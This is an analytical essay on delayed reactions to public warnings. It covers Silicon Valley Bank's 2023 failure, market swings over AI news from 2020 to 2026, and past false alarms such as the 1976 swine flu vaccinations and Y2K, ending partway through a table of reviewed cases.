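SVB was the 16th-largest bank in the United States. It served about half of the country's venture-backed technology and life sciences companies, young firms that rely on investors' money until they make a profit. Its deposits rose from $102 billion to $189 billion during the investment boom of 2021 (Kinder, McCrum and colleagues, 2023, *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers*). SVB put much of this money into long-dated mortgage bonds from US government agencies. The agencies were almost certain to pay, but the bonds yielded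 only 1.64% a year.

### How safe bonds lost $16 billion

When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value because buyers can get new ones that pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.64% a year is worth $100 if new bonds pay the same, but only about $81 if new bonds pay 4%. For a whole portfolio, bankers use a shortcut based on duration, which is roughly the average time until the bonds' payments arrive:

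percentage loss ≈ duration in years × rise in interest rates in percentage points.

The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives a duration of 6.2 years for SVB's largest group of bonds at the end of 2022. At that duration, a rise of 2.7 percentage points in interest rates would cut the bonds' value by about 17%, which is close to how far it fell as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised rates to fight inflation.

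A bank that keeps the ten-year bond to the end still gets its $100 back. US accounting rules therefore let banks classify bonds as "held to maturity" if they intend to keep them and are able to. The bank lists these bonds at roughly what it paid and must disclose their market value, but a fall in that value doesn't reduce its reported equity, which is what it owns minus what it owes. If it sells some of them, it generally has to restate the rest at market value. SVB could not sell even a small part of this portfolio without recording the loss on all of it.

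SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-Q* (2022), its filing for the third quarter, gave these figures:

| SVB on 30 September 2022 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Held-to-maturity bonds, as listed in the accounts | 93.3 |
| The same bonds at market value | 77.4 |
| Unrealized loss | 15.9 |
| Shareholders' equity | 15.5 |
| Equity without preferred shares and goodwill | 11.5 |

The loss was larger than the bank's entire equity, up from under $1 billion nine months earlier. SVB printed the market value in parentheses on the balance sheet itself, so readers didn't have to search the footnotes.

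SVB could still have survived. More than half of its deposits paid no interest, and borrowing for nothing while market rates are high is an advantage that does not appear on a bank's balance sheet. If depositors stayed, SVB could wait for its bonds to mature. But the government normally insures only the first $250,000 of a customer's deposits, and about 94% of the money at SVB was uninsured.

### The warnings and the share price

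The filing contained the loss but did not explain how it could bring down the bank. William C. Martin, a former hedge fund manager, explained this on Twitter on 18 January 2023. *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* (Lee, 2023) reports that Martin compared the $15.9 billion loss with the bank's $11.5 billion of equity. In his firm's newsletter (Raging Capital Ventures, 2023), Martin quotes his warning that withdrawals might force SVB to raise new equity or sell the bonds at a loss. The evidence date is therefore 18 January.

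On 22 February Kinder and her co-authors warned in the *Financial Times* that SVB's unrealized loss was nearly as large as its market value of $17 billion. They also reported that Silvergate, a smaller Californian bank, had lost $718 million by selling held-to-maturity bonds to pay departing customers. The next day Byrne Hobart, whose newsletter was popular with venture capitalists, wrote that SVB had been "technically insolvent last quarter", according to Fortune (2023).

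Some short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had acted earlier. *Silicon Rupture* (Norris, 2023) describes a British fund that had been betting against SVB for six months when the bank failed. Short selling of SVB's shares had been increasing since April 2022.

Readers had some reason to discount these warnings. Martin was betting against the shares. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, told the *Financial Times* that he did not intend to sell the bonds and could raise about $90 billion in other ways. Wells Fargo analysts had written in January that the cheap shares seemed like "the deal of the century". On 1 March, 12 analysts rated the shares a buy, 11 a hold and one a sell. Martin could not persuade two close friends to move their money.

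Investors had already reacted to some of SVB's problems. Its market value peaked at more than $44 billion in 2021, then fell as technology investment slowed and the bond losses grew. But the shares were fairly stable in early 2023, even as the warnings became more specific. That stability doesn't prove that investors thought the bank was safe. If SVB was going to be worth either $20 billion or, if it failed, nothing, a market value of $17 billion implied a 15% chance of failure. The shares did not collapse until 9 March, 50 days after Martin's thread and about four months after the filing.

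### What the supervisors knew

The Federal Reserve was also SVB's main federal supervisor. Its review of that supervision, published in April 2023, shows that examiners had found many of the bank's problems. Their findings were confidential, so depositors could not have seen them.

In November 2021 examiners sent SVB six findings about its liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. SVB then improved its stress tests, which estimate how much cash a bank would need in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that by September 2022 the new tests showed shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days. SVB was apparently violating a rule that had applied to it since July, but examiners, who had described its liquidity as sufficient in August, did not cite the violation. In October the bank changed its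 tests' assumptions, which reduced the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Examiners knew about the change and planned to assess it in 2023.

Examiners were also slow to act on interest rate risk. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, they noticed deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. Meanwhile, SVB was removing hedges that protected it against rising rates. Examiners planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest rate risk, but it failed before they did. A Federal Reserve list shows that SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, including 13 about computer systems, data or cybersecurity and only one about interest rate risk.

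Senior officials knew about the bond losses too. An internal report in June 2022 listed SVB among the banks with the highest unrealized losses relative to their capital. On 14 February 2023, staff used SVB as an example when they briefed the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* notes that the next steps they discussed included staff training and making banks more aware of the risk. The internal reports did not cover the possibility of a rapid run by uninsured depositors.

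The review gives several reasons for the delay. Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. SVB was still profitable. A new team took over in 2021, a few months after the old team rated the bank's management satisfactory, and did not want to change that rating without further examinations. The review also attributes the delay partly to changes in 2019 that weakened the requirements for banks of SVB's size.

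Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) puts more of the blame on supervisors, arguing that they knew SVB was breaking existing standards and failed to enforce them. The stress tests support this, since examiners could have acted on the shortfall without a new rule. But the weaker rules probably help explain why nobody examined SVB's liquidity thoroughly until late 2021.

### The run, 8 to 10 March 2023

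On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. It added that two rating agencies were considering downgrades. On the same day, Silvergate announced that it would close.

A careful reader would have learned little from the loss itself, because SVB had sold a different group of bonds, classified as "available for sale", which its balance sheet already listed at market value. The news was that the bank urgently needed cash and equity, as Martin had warned it might. This trigger therefore contained more information than the front-page story about EntreMed, but depositors could have read about the much larger loss months earlier.

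On Thursday at about 9 a.m. Eastern time, tweets with SVB's stock ticker, which investors use, increased sharply. Tweets using the bank's ordinary name followed about two and a half hours later, according to *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023). Venture capitalists told the companies they had invested in to withdraw their deposits, and SVB's shares fell 60%. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion that day, according to slides that the economist Amit Seru presented at ABFER, an Asian research network.

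SVB told its supervisors to expect withdrawal requests of more than $100 billion on Friday. Added to Thursday's withdrawals, that would have been about four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve lends to banks that pledge bonds as security, but SVB had pledged few, had never tested the process and could not transfer more bonds in time. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, less than two days after the announcement.

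The government then protected all of SVB's deposits, so customers who had stayed did not lose their money, though on Thursday they could not have counted on that protection.

Social media may have made runs worse at other banks. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) ranked banks by how much Twitter users had discussed them before the run. The top third lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks, and neither bond losses nor uninsured deposits explained the gap. Banks with more Twitter exposure also tended to lose more uninsured deposits. This evidence is only suggestive because people may tweet most about banks whose customers already talk to each other a lot, and those customers could start a run without Twitter.

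### Five hundred banks with larger losses

SVB's bond losses were not especially unusual. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated the market value of US banks' loans and bonds after interest rates rose. The average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value, and the total loss was about $2.2 trillion. About 500 banks, or 10%, had larger unrecognized losses than SVB, and a similar share had less capital.

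Uninsured deposits funded 78% of SVB's assets, and only 1% of banks had a higher share. Cash and securities made up 62% of its assets, so SVB does not fit well with older theories in which a run ruins a healthy bank because it cannot sell its loans quickly. Jiang and her co-authors propose a model in which a run can destroy a bank even if the bank can sell everything at market prices.

Suppose a bank owes depositors $90, of which $70 is uninsured, and rising rates have cut the market value of its assets from $100 to $85. If the depositors stay, their low-interest deposits are worth another $10 to the bank, so it has $95 to cover the $90 it owes. If the uninsured depositors leave, the bank loses most of that $10 and cannot repay everyone from the $85. Each uninsured depositor therefore does best by doing what the others do. If the assets had fallen only to $95, the bank could have repaid everyone,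 and nobody would have had a reason to run.

This may explain why SVB's shares were still worth $17 billion in February. Shareholders who expected depositors to stay could reasonably value the bank well above zero, and it could become worthless to them two weeks later even if its bonds lost no more value.

In the March 2023 version of their study, Jiang and colleagues calculated that if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew their money, almost 190 banks might be unable to repay insured depositors in full. By early 2024 only a few banks had failed, including Signature Bank and First Republic, which also had large losses and many uninsured depositors. The other banks weren't necessarily false alarms, because the government stepped in to stop the runs. But while analysts could identify vulnerable banks from their balance sheets, they couldn't tell from those alone which ones would have a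 run.

### Why nobody could name the date

Many depositors in a run withdraw their money only after enough others have, so they have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and all of them act. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person acts, although the average threshold rises by just 0.01, from 49.50 to 49.51.

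*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) states that, in general, a cascade reaches everyone in a group of *N* only if, for every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The altered group fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. The paper also describes a group in which everybody would act as soon as one other person did. This group is much readier to act than Granovetter's, but nobody acts because nobody is willing to go first.

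A bank's customers could be in a similar position. Someone who would leave as soon as a few others did looks like a loyal customer until that happens, so calm depositors are weak evidence of a safe bank. Depositors also have less reason to delay than the traders in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, who earn more by staying in a bubble while it grows. Nobody measured how many departures it would have taken to make each SVB customer leave, but the announcement of 8 March plausibly lowered that number for many of them at once. Many customers also shared the same investors, so they could quickly find out who was leaving.

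Macy and Evtushenko qualify Granovetter's conclusion. They simulated groups in which people occasionally act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after reaching it. A little of this randomness made the outcome more predictable, especially in large groups, because somebody would eventually act early and restart a stalled cascade. We may therefore be able to predict that a cascade will happen without knowing when.

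Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors who would all follow the first to leave, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaving on any given day for private reasons. The chance that a run starts on a particular day is about 1%, so the average wait is about 100 days. But there is roughly a 10% chance that the run starts within 11 days and a 10% chance that it takes more than 229. An analyst who knew these numbers could not predict the month the bank would fail. Martin, who had identified the cause in January, said after the collapse that he "never thought it was going to play out this quickly".

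## Three late market reactions to AI, 2020 to 2026

Anyone could calculate SVB's bond losses from the bank's own accounts. The effect of AI on a company's profits is much harder to calculate, and investors have changed their minds about it several times since 2020. Three of the largest changes came after the AI developments that prompted them were already public.

| Episode | Early public evidence | Main price move | Lag |
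|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Nvidia | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Nvidia up 24%, 25 May 2023 | 3 years |
| DeepSeek | V3 report, late December 2024 | Nvidia down 17%, 27 January 2025 | 1 month |
| Software shares | Better AI coding tools, late 2025 | Thomson Reuters down nearly 18%, 3 February 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

These lags are upper limits, because in each case something new also happened between the first evidence and the price move.

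### GPT-3, ChatGPT and Nvidia

On 28 May 2020 the AI company OpenAI published a paper about GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word in a text). GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions. OpenAI asked people to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by humans, and they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

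OpenAI researchers had also reported in January 2020 that prediction error fell steadily as they used more computing power. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where *C* is the computing power, so ten times as much computing power cut the error by about 11%. A reader of both papers could have concluded that AI companies would want enormous numbers of chips if customers would pay for better models, though neither paper showed that they would.

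ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was the first good evidence of demand from the general public. A million people signed up in five days. It ran on an improved version of GPT-3 that had finished training early that year, so much of its ability to write and answer questions was already known, although OpenAI had made it better at following instructions.

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Its share price more than doubled between the start of 2023 and 24 May, when the company forecast revenue of $11 billion for the quarter then under way. Analysts had expected about $7.2 billion. The shares rose 24% the next day, which added about $184 billion to the company's value.

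Investors didn't react late to the forecast, which was the first hard proof that companies were buying AI chips on this scale. EntreMed's jump in 1998, by contrast, followed an article with almost no new facts. It is harder to say whether investors should have taken the possibility of such demand more seriously from 2020 to 2022. Nvidia lost about half its value in 2022, but interest rates were rising and its sales to gamers were collapsing, so its share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of language models.

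With hindsight, the jump was too small. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter turned out to be $13.5 billion, and its market value rose roughly sixfold, from about $0.94 trillion after the jump to a record of about $5.7 trillion in autumn 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). That doesn't prove investors should have paid six times as much in May 2023, because a lot of good news arrived later. Nvidia is also an obvious example only because we now know how well it did.

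### DeepSeek

In late December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 and a report on its training. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, far less than people thought leading American models cost. It multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and explained that the figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

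On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Anyone could download it, or pay DeepSeek to run it for less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for o1. US markets were closed that day for a holiday, and Nvidia's shares rose over the rest of the week, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers.

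Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and well-known technology investors discussed it on social media. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time.

Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply. But the cost figure was a month old, and R1 had been available for a week. Over the weekend, investors mainly learned that the app was popular and that other investors were worried, so this case resembles EntreMed more closely than Nvidia's 2023 forecast did. A short delay was still reasonable, since engineers needed a few days to test whether R1 was as good as DeepSeek claimed.

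The fear also depended on an assumption about demand. If the cost of using AI falls to 1/*k* of its old level and people use *m* times as much, then

new spending = old spending × *m* / *k*.

If the cost of using AI falls to a tenth, total spending halves when people use five times as much and doubles when they use twenty times as much. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued similarly in 1865 that more efficient steam engines raised total coal consumption because they became useful in more places. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, cited Jevons during the DeepSeek selloff.

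So far Nadella has been right. AI companies bought more chips than before, and Nvidia's shares passed their earlier price by June 2025, despite another slump in April over tariffs. Investors who sold on 27 January misjudged demand, though they may have been right that it was uncertain.

### Software shares

Many business software companies charge a subscription for each employee who uses their product. AI threatens this business because customers may build their own software with AI coding tools, or employ fewer people and need fewer subscriptions. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) dates a sudden improvement in these coding tools to late 2025.

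Some investors were already acting by then. According to S&P Global (2026), borrowed shares rose from about 0.6% of the North American software sector's market value in the summer of 2025 to over 1% by mid-January 2026. Investors mostly borrow shares to bet that their price will fall. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, lost about 22% of its value in 2025.

On Friday 30 January Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, released plug-ins that adapted its office assistant, Claude Cowork, to legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. Shares in companies that sell legal information and software fell heavily the following Tuesday. The selling began with two European companies, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff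 in data analytics and software stocks* (Oguh, Indyk and Masoni, 2026) reports that RELX lost 14%, Wolters Kluwer about 13%, Thomson Reuters nearly 18% and LegalZoom almost 20%. The S&P 500 fell less than 1%.

Lawyers could already use AI models to review contracts, often through products that other companies had built on top of Claude. The news may have been that Anthropic was now selling its own legal product. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) asks whether law departments would now go straight to the AI developers to save money. This was real information about competition, but one set of plug-ins doesn't obviously justify the largest one-day fall in RELX's shares since 1988. "Sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later," a portfolio manager told Oguh and her co-authors.

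S&P Global found that most software companies were still meeting or beating earnings forecasts. Their shares could reasonably fall anyway, because a share price depends on profits many years away. In the simplest model, a company whose profits grow forever at a steady rate is worth

price = next year's profit / (*r* − *g*),

where *r* is the return investors demand and *g* is the growth rate. If *r* is 9% and *g* is 5%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors cut their estimate of *g* to 3.6%, it is worth only 18.5 times that profit, a fall of 26%, even though nothing has yet happened to its earnings.

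### A market fall partly caused by fiction

The next trigger contained even less news. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a fictional memo dated June 2028, which it called "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which then improves enough to replace more workers. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less, so other companies cut costs by buying more AI. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

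The Dow Jones index of large US companies lost more than 800 points the next day. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, considers the memo the main reason. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes its main points. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. Replacing office workers on the scale Citrini imagined would take far more computing power than was in use, and the extra demand would make computing more expensive. Companies would stop replacing workers at a task once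 the computing for it cost more than a worker.

Citadel also argued that the money companies save on wages reaches consumers as lower prices or owners as profits, and that most of it gets spent or invested. Citrini's spiral therefore requires wages to collapse and the owners of AI companies to leave most of their new income unspent. That is a strong objection to the 38% crash, but a weaker one to the idea that workers would suffer. Lichtenberg notes that wages in Britain stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution while output per person rose, a period the economist Robert Allen named "Engels' pause".

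Some of the shares recovered quickly. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Claude Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and others, and Thomson Reuters gained 11%, according to the Law Gazette. But the software sector as a whole kept falling, and the S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% from late January to its low in April. Traders called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS).

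*US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that by 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, and several said that investors had greatly overestimated the threat from AI. In August, *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, 2026) had already called the selloff a misguided panic.

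The verdict became less clear within weeks. In its memo, Citrini had imagined shares of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, falling 18% in October 2026. They actually fell 26.5% on 29 October (24/7 Wall St., *ServiceNow (NOW) Leads the Session's Decliners With a 26.53% Drop*, 2026). By 17 November they were down 38%, although the company's revenue had beaten expectations, according to *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days* (Phillips, 2026).

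This was a remarkable guess, but it doesn't confirm Citrini's explanation that ServiceNow's customers would lay off staff and cancel their subscriptions. Google and the chip company Marvell also lost about 13% on 29 October, so investors were not selling shares only in companies that AI might replace. Salesforce, another big software company, fell more than 10% on 2 December after forecasting that revenue growth would slow from 13% to between 8% and 10%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

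The investors who sold in February were probably wrong about how soon AI would hurt software companies, but they may still be right about the long run, which matters more for *g* than a few good quarters. One strategist told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centers will be available to run AI coding tools.

### Matt Shumer's comparison with February 2020

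Between the plug-ins and the Citrini memo, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, posted an essay, "Something Big Is Happening", that drew tens of millions of views on X within days. In the shortened version that *Fortune* reprinted, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when few people were worried about a virus overseas. He thinks AI is in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

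Shumer's evidence is mostly personal. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished software that the AI has already tested. A few months earlier, he had to correct it as it worked. He expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within one to five years, and says most people don't expect this because they tried older or free versions. He advises them to save money, be careful about new debt and spend an hour a day using the best models.

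The essay warns of a plausible mechanism but is vague about its scale. Writing software suits AI unusually well because a program can be run to see if it works. Shumer's company also sells AI products. He may still be right, but a reader in another profession could not tell from his experience how soon the same thing would happen to them.

John Coogan, who co-hosts a technology talk show, replied the next day in *AI Is Not Covid*. He agrees that the new coding models are remarkable but dislikes the comparison. COVID-19 cases grew exponentially at first, then leveled off because the virus ran out of people to infect. He expects AI to change society in a series of such S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust. He also points out that anyone could catch the virus, whereas a surgeon or a teacher may barely notice better coding tools.

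The curve itself is not much comfort. In the standard S-shaped model, something of size *N* with a ceiling of *K* grows at the rate

*r* × (1 − *N* / *K*),

where *r* is its growth rate at the start. At 1% of its ceiling, it is still growing at 99% of its original rate, so people who are about to be overwhelmed see almost the same thing as they would on a true exponential. Coogan's point about bottlenecks is better. The virus spread without anyone's permission, but a hospital or law firm has to decide to use AI, and may take years to do so.

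In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that borrows Shumer's title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object to his tone. They think comparing AI to a pandemic frightens the public and encourages legislators to restrict a technology that could help people. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier's examples of useful AI, such as a tool that helps stroke survivors speak, are good reasons to want the technology, but they don't address whether office workers are about to lose their jobs.

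Investors in February 2026 were less calm than Shumer's comparison suggests. He mentions that software companies had just lost $1 trillion of value in a week. These investors more closely resembled those who, in early 2020, at first sold only companies with ties to China. In Citrini's imaginary memo, investors make the same mistake about AI by treating it as a problem for software companies when it threatens the whole economy. Nobody yet knows whether treating AI this way is a mistake.

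### The opposite fear in November 2026

In February, Opening Bell Daily wrote that investors had stopped comparing AI to the dot-com bubble and started worrying that it would make entire industries obsolete. By autumn many were worried about a bubble again. US technology shares fell sharply on 29 and 30 October as investors questioned whether AI spending would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026).

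On 5 November, two days after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and Nvidia 9.3%. Stanciuc notes that the Dow had risen 3% the day before, when the election results were already known, so the results alone can't easily explain the timing.

The worst week came later that month. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 10% in the week to 20 November, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Nvidia lost 23% even though it had just announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. *The Economy Is Low Key Crashing Right Now* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November and that they fell back almost to their offer price of $83 the next day.

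Investors had good reason to worry about how AI companies were paying for their data centers. Croucher cites a European Central Bank review that found most of the largest US cloud companies were spending more cash than they earned in 2026 and borrowing to cover the gap. The bank also cited forecasts that big US technology companies could invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

A company that borrows $100 billion at 5% interest to buy chips that last five years needs to earn about $23 billion a year from them, after running costs, to break even. At 8% interest, it needs about $25 billion. If the chips are obsolete after three years, it needs about $37 billion even at 5%. Higher interest rates make it harder to break even, but how long the chips stay useful and how much customers will pay matter more.

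The pattern of losses in early November fits a worry about financing. Baker (2026) found in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and has no other large business, lost 15.4% in the first week of the month. Amazon, which has other sources of profit, gained 7.9%.

Other things were going on too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month (the board reinstated him on 23 November), US interest rates were rising, and investors expected the new Congress to regulate AI more strictly. A strategist quoted in Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) said there was no compelling evidence yet that AI spending had peaked. By the end of November, Oracle and CoreWeave had made big gains as investors bet that AI spending would continue, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status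 check* (2026).

In February investors feared that AI would work too well for software companies to survive, and in November they feared that it would not earn enough to repay those building it. Both fears could come true if AI replaces a great deal of office work but competition keeps the price of AI so low that data center owners lose money. Croucher compares the situation to the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more network capacity than they could sell. Demand eventually caught up, but by then many of the companies that built the networks had gone bankrupt.

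## False alarms, quick recognition and the problem of hindsight

Ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster, when we know where to look. In the cases of the ozone layer, subprime mortgages, COVID-19, Ukraine and Silicon Valley Bank, a warning came true and many people reacted late. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often people are right to ignore a warning, or how often they act on one quickly.

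### How looking back misleads

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was, once we know how it turned out. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won, and they put the chance at more than half.

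Even a historian who reads only documents from before each event can choose a misleading set of events. Suppose investors hear 100 equally well-argued warnings, of which 10 come true. They act quickly on 4 of those 10 and late on the other 6. Someone who studies famous surprises will find only the 6 and conclude that people foolishly ignore good warnings. But an investor who dismissed all 100 would have been right 90 times, and because the warnings were equally well argued, nobody could have known which 10 to believe.

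Dismissing all the warnings could still have been a mistake, since a 10% chance of disaster can justify preparing, as Scott Alexander argued about COVID-19. If acting on a warning costs $1 million and prevents $20 million of damage when the warning is true, acting on 100 warnings would cost $100 million. It would prevent $200 million of damage if 10 of them came true, but only $40 million if 2 did. The right policy therefore depends on the base rate, the share of similar warnings that come true.

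### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976 several soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in 1976.

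Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that officials had good reasons to expect a pandemic. New strains usually appeared at low levels late in one flu season and came back as an epidemic in the next. Every new strain scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. On 24 March, about two months after the outbreak, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

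The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the CDC suspended the program because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The agency had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

The false alarm doesn't make the decision a bad one. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, a $135 million program was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. State spending and lawsuits later raised the cost to roughly $225 million, which would raise the threshold to about 12%. Hansen and Tickner doubt that officials overreacted, given what scientists knew.

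Officials are easier to criticize for paying so little attention to an alternative. At a CDC advisory meeting in March, one member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer thought it would then take too long to distribute. Experience in 1957 supported his concern, since doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before massive outbreaks began. But the minutes show no real discussion of the idea.

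### The year-2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits and so could treat 2000 as 1900. The repair was simple in principle, but The New York Review of Books explained beforehand that it would be a huge job because programmers had to find every date in every program, often in obscure places. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

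People who worked on the Y2K repairs say the repairs are the reason so little went wrong. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, was already arguing on 6 January that the benefits had exceeded the costs. But *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes most of the spending as unproductive or misdirected. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had made fun of the scare in 1999. His best evidence, from *Mini Y2K on the way* (Quiggin, 2005), is that countries that did almost nothing had no trouble either.

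This is strong evidence against a worldwide catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste. Countries that did little may have relied less on old custom-built programs, and they could use commercial software that its makers had already fixed.

Not all of the skepticism about Y2K is hindsight, because some officials were calm beforehand. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, because firms knew exactly when the problem would arise and could plan for it.

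Twenty-five years later, hardly anyone has changed their mind about the Y2K repairs, and Quiggin notes in *Y2K* that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research to settle the question. A short US report called the repairs a success but concluded that small businesses had been right to wait and fix whatever broke. The best answer available may be that some large systems needed repair in advance and a lot of the other work could have waited.

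The dispute also shows that selection can hide successful warnings. If people act in time and prevent a disaster, the warning looks much like a false alarm afterward, and nobody adds the averted disaster to a list of shocks.

### Two early forecasts about AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do better within five years. In 2025 US programs offered a record number of training places in radiology.

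Hinton later said he had been thinking only of analyzing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so a program that reads scans well does not replace them. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would have had too few radiologists by the 2020s.

Simon's forecast looks less foolish in 2026 than it did in 1985, since AI models can now do many kinds of office work. He may turn out to have been decades early. But anyone who planned for it to come true by 1985 was relying on a false forecast.

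These two examples can't give us a base rate. Skeptics cite them because they failed, just as people who worry about AI cite February 2020 because the warnings about COVID-19 came true. Many recent AI forecasts have erred in the other direction, by expecting too little.

### How many alarms are false?

Calculating a base rate requires a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. In two reviews, researchers have tried to count false alarms more systematically, and the reviews give quite different impressions.

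Hansen and Tickner wrote a review of alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency in 2013. An earlier agency volume had covered only real dangers that governments ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts, including some from industry and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

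They then checked each case against the latest scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. The cases divided up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
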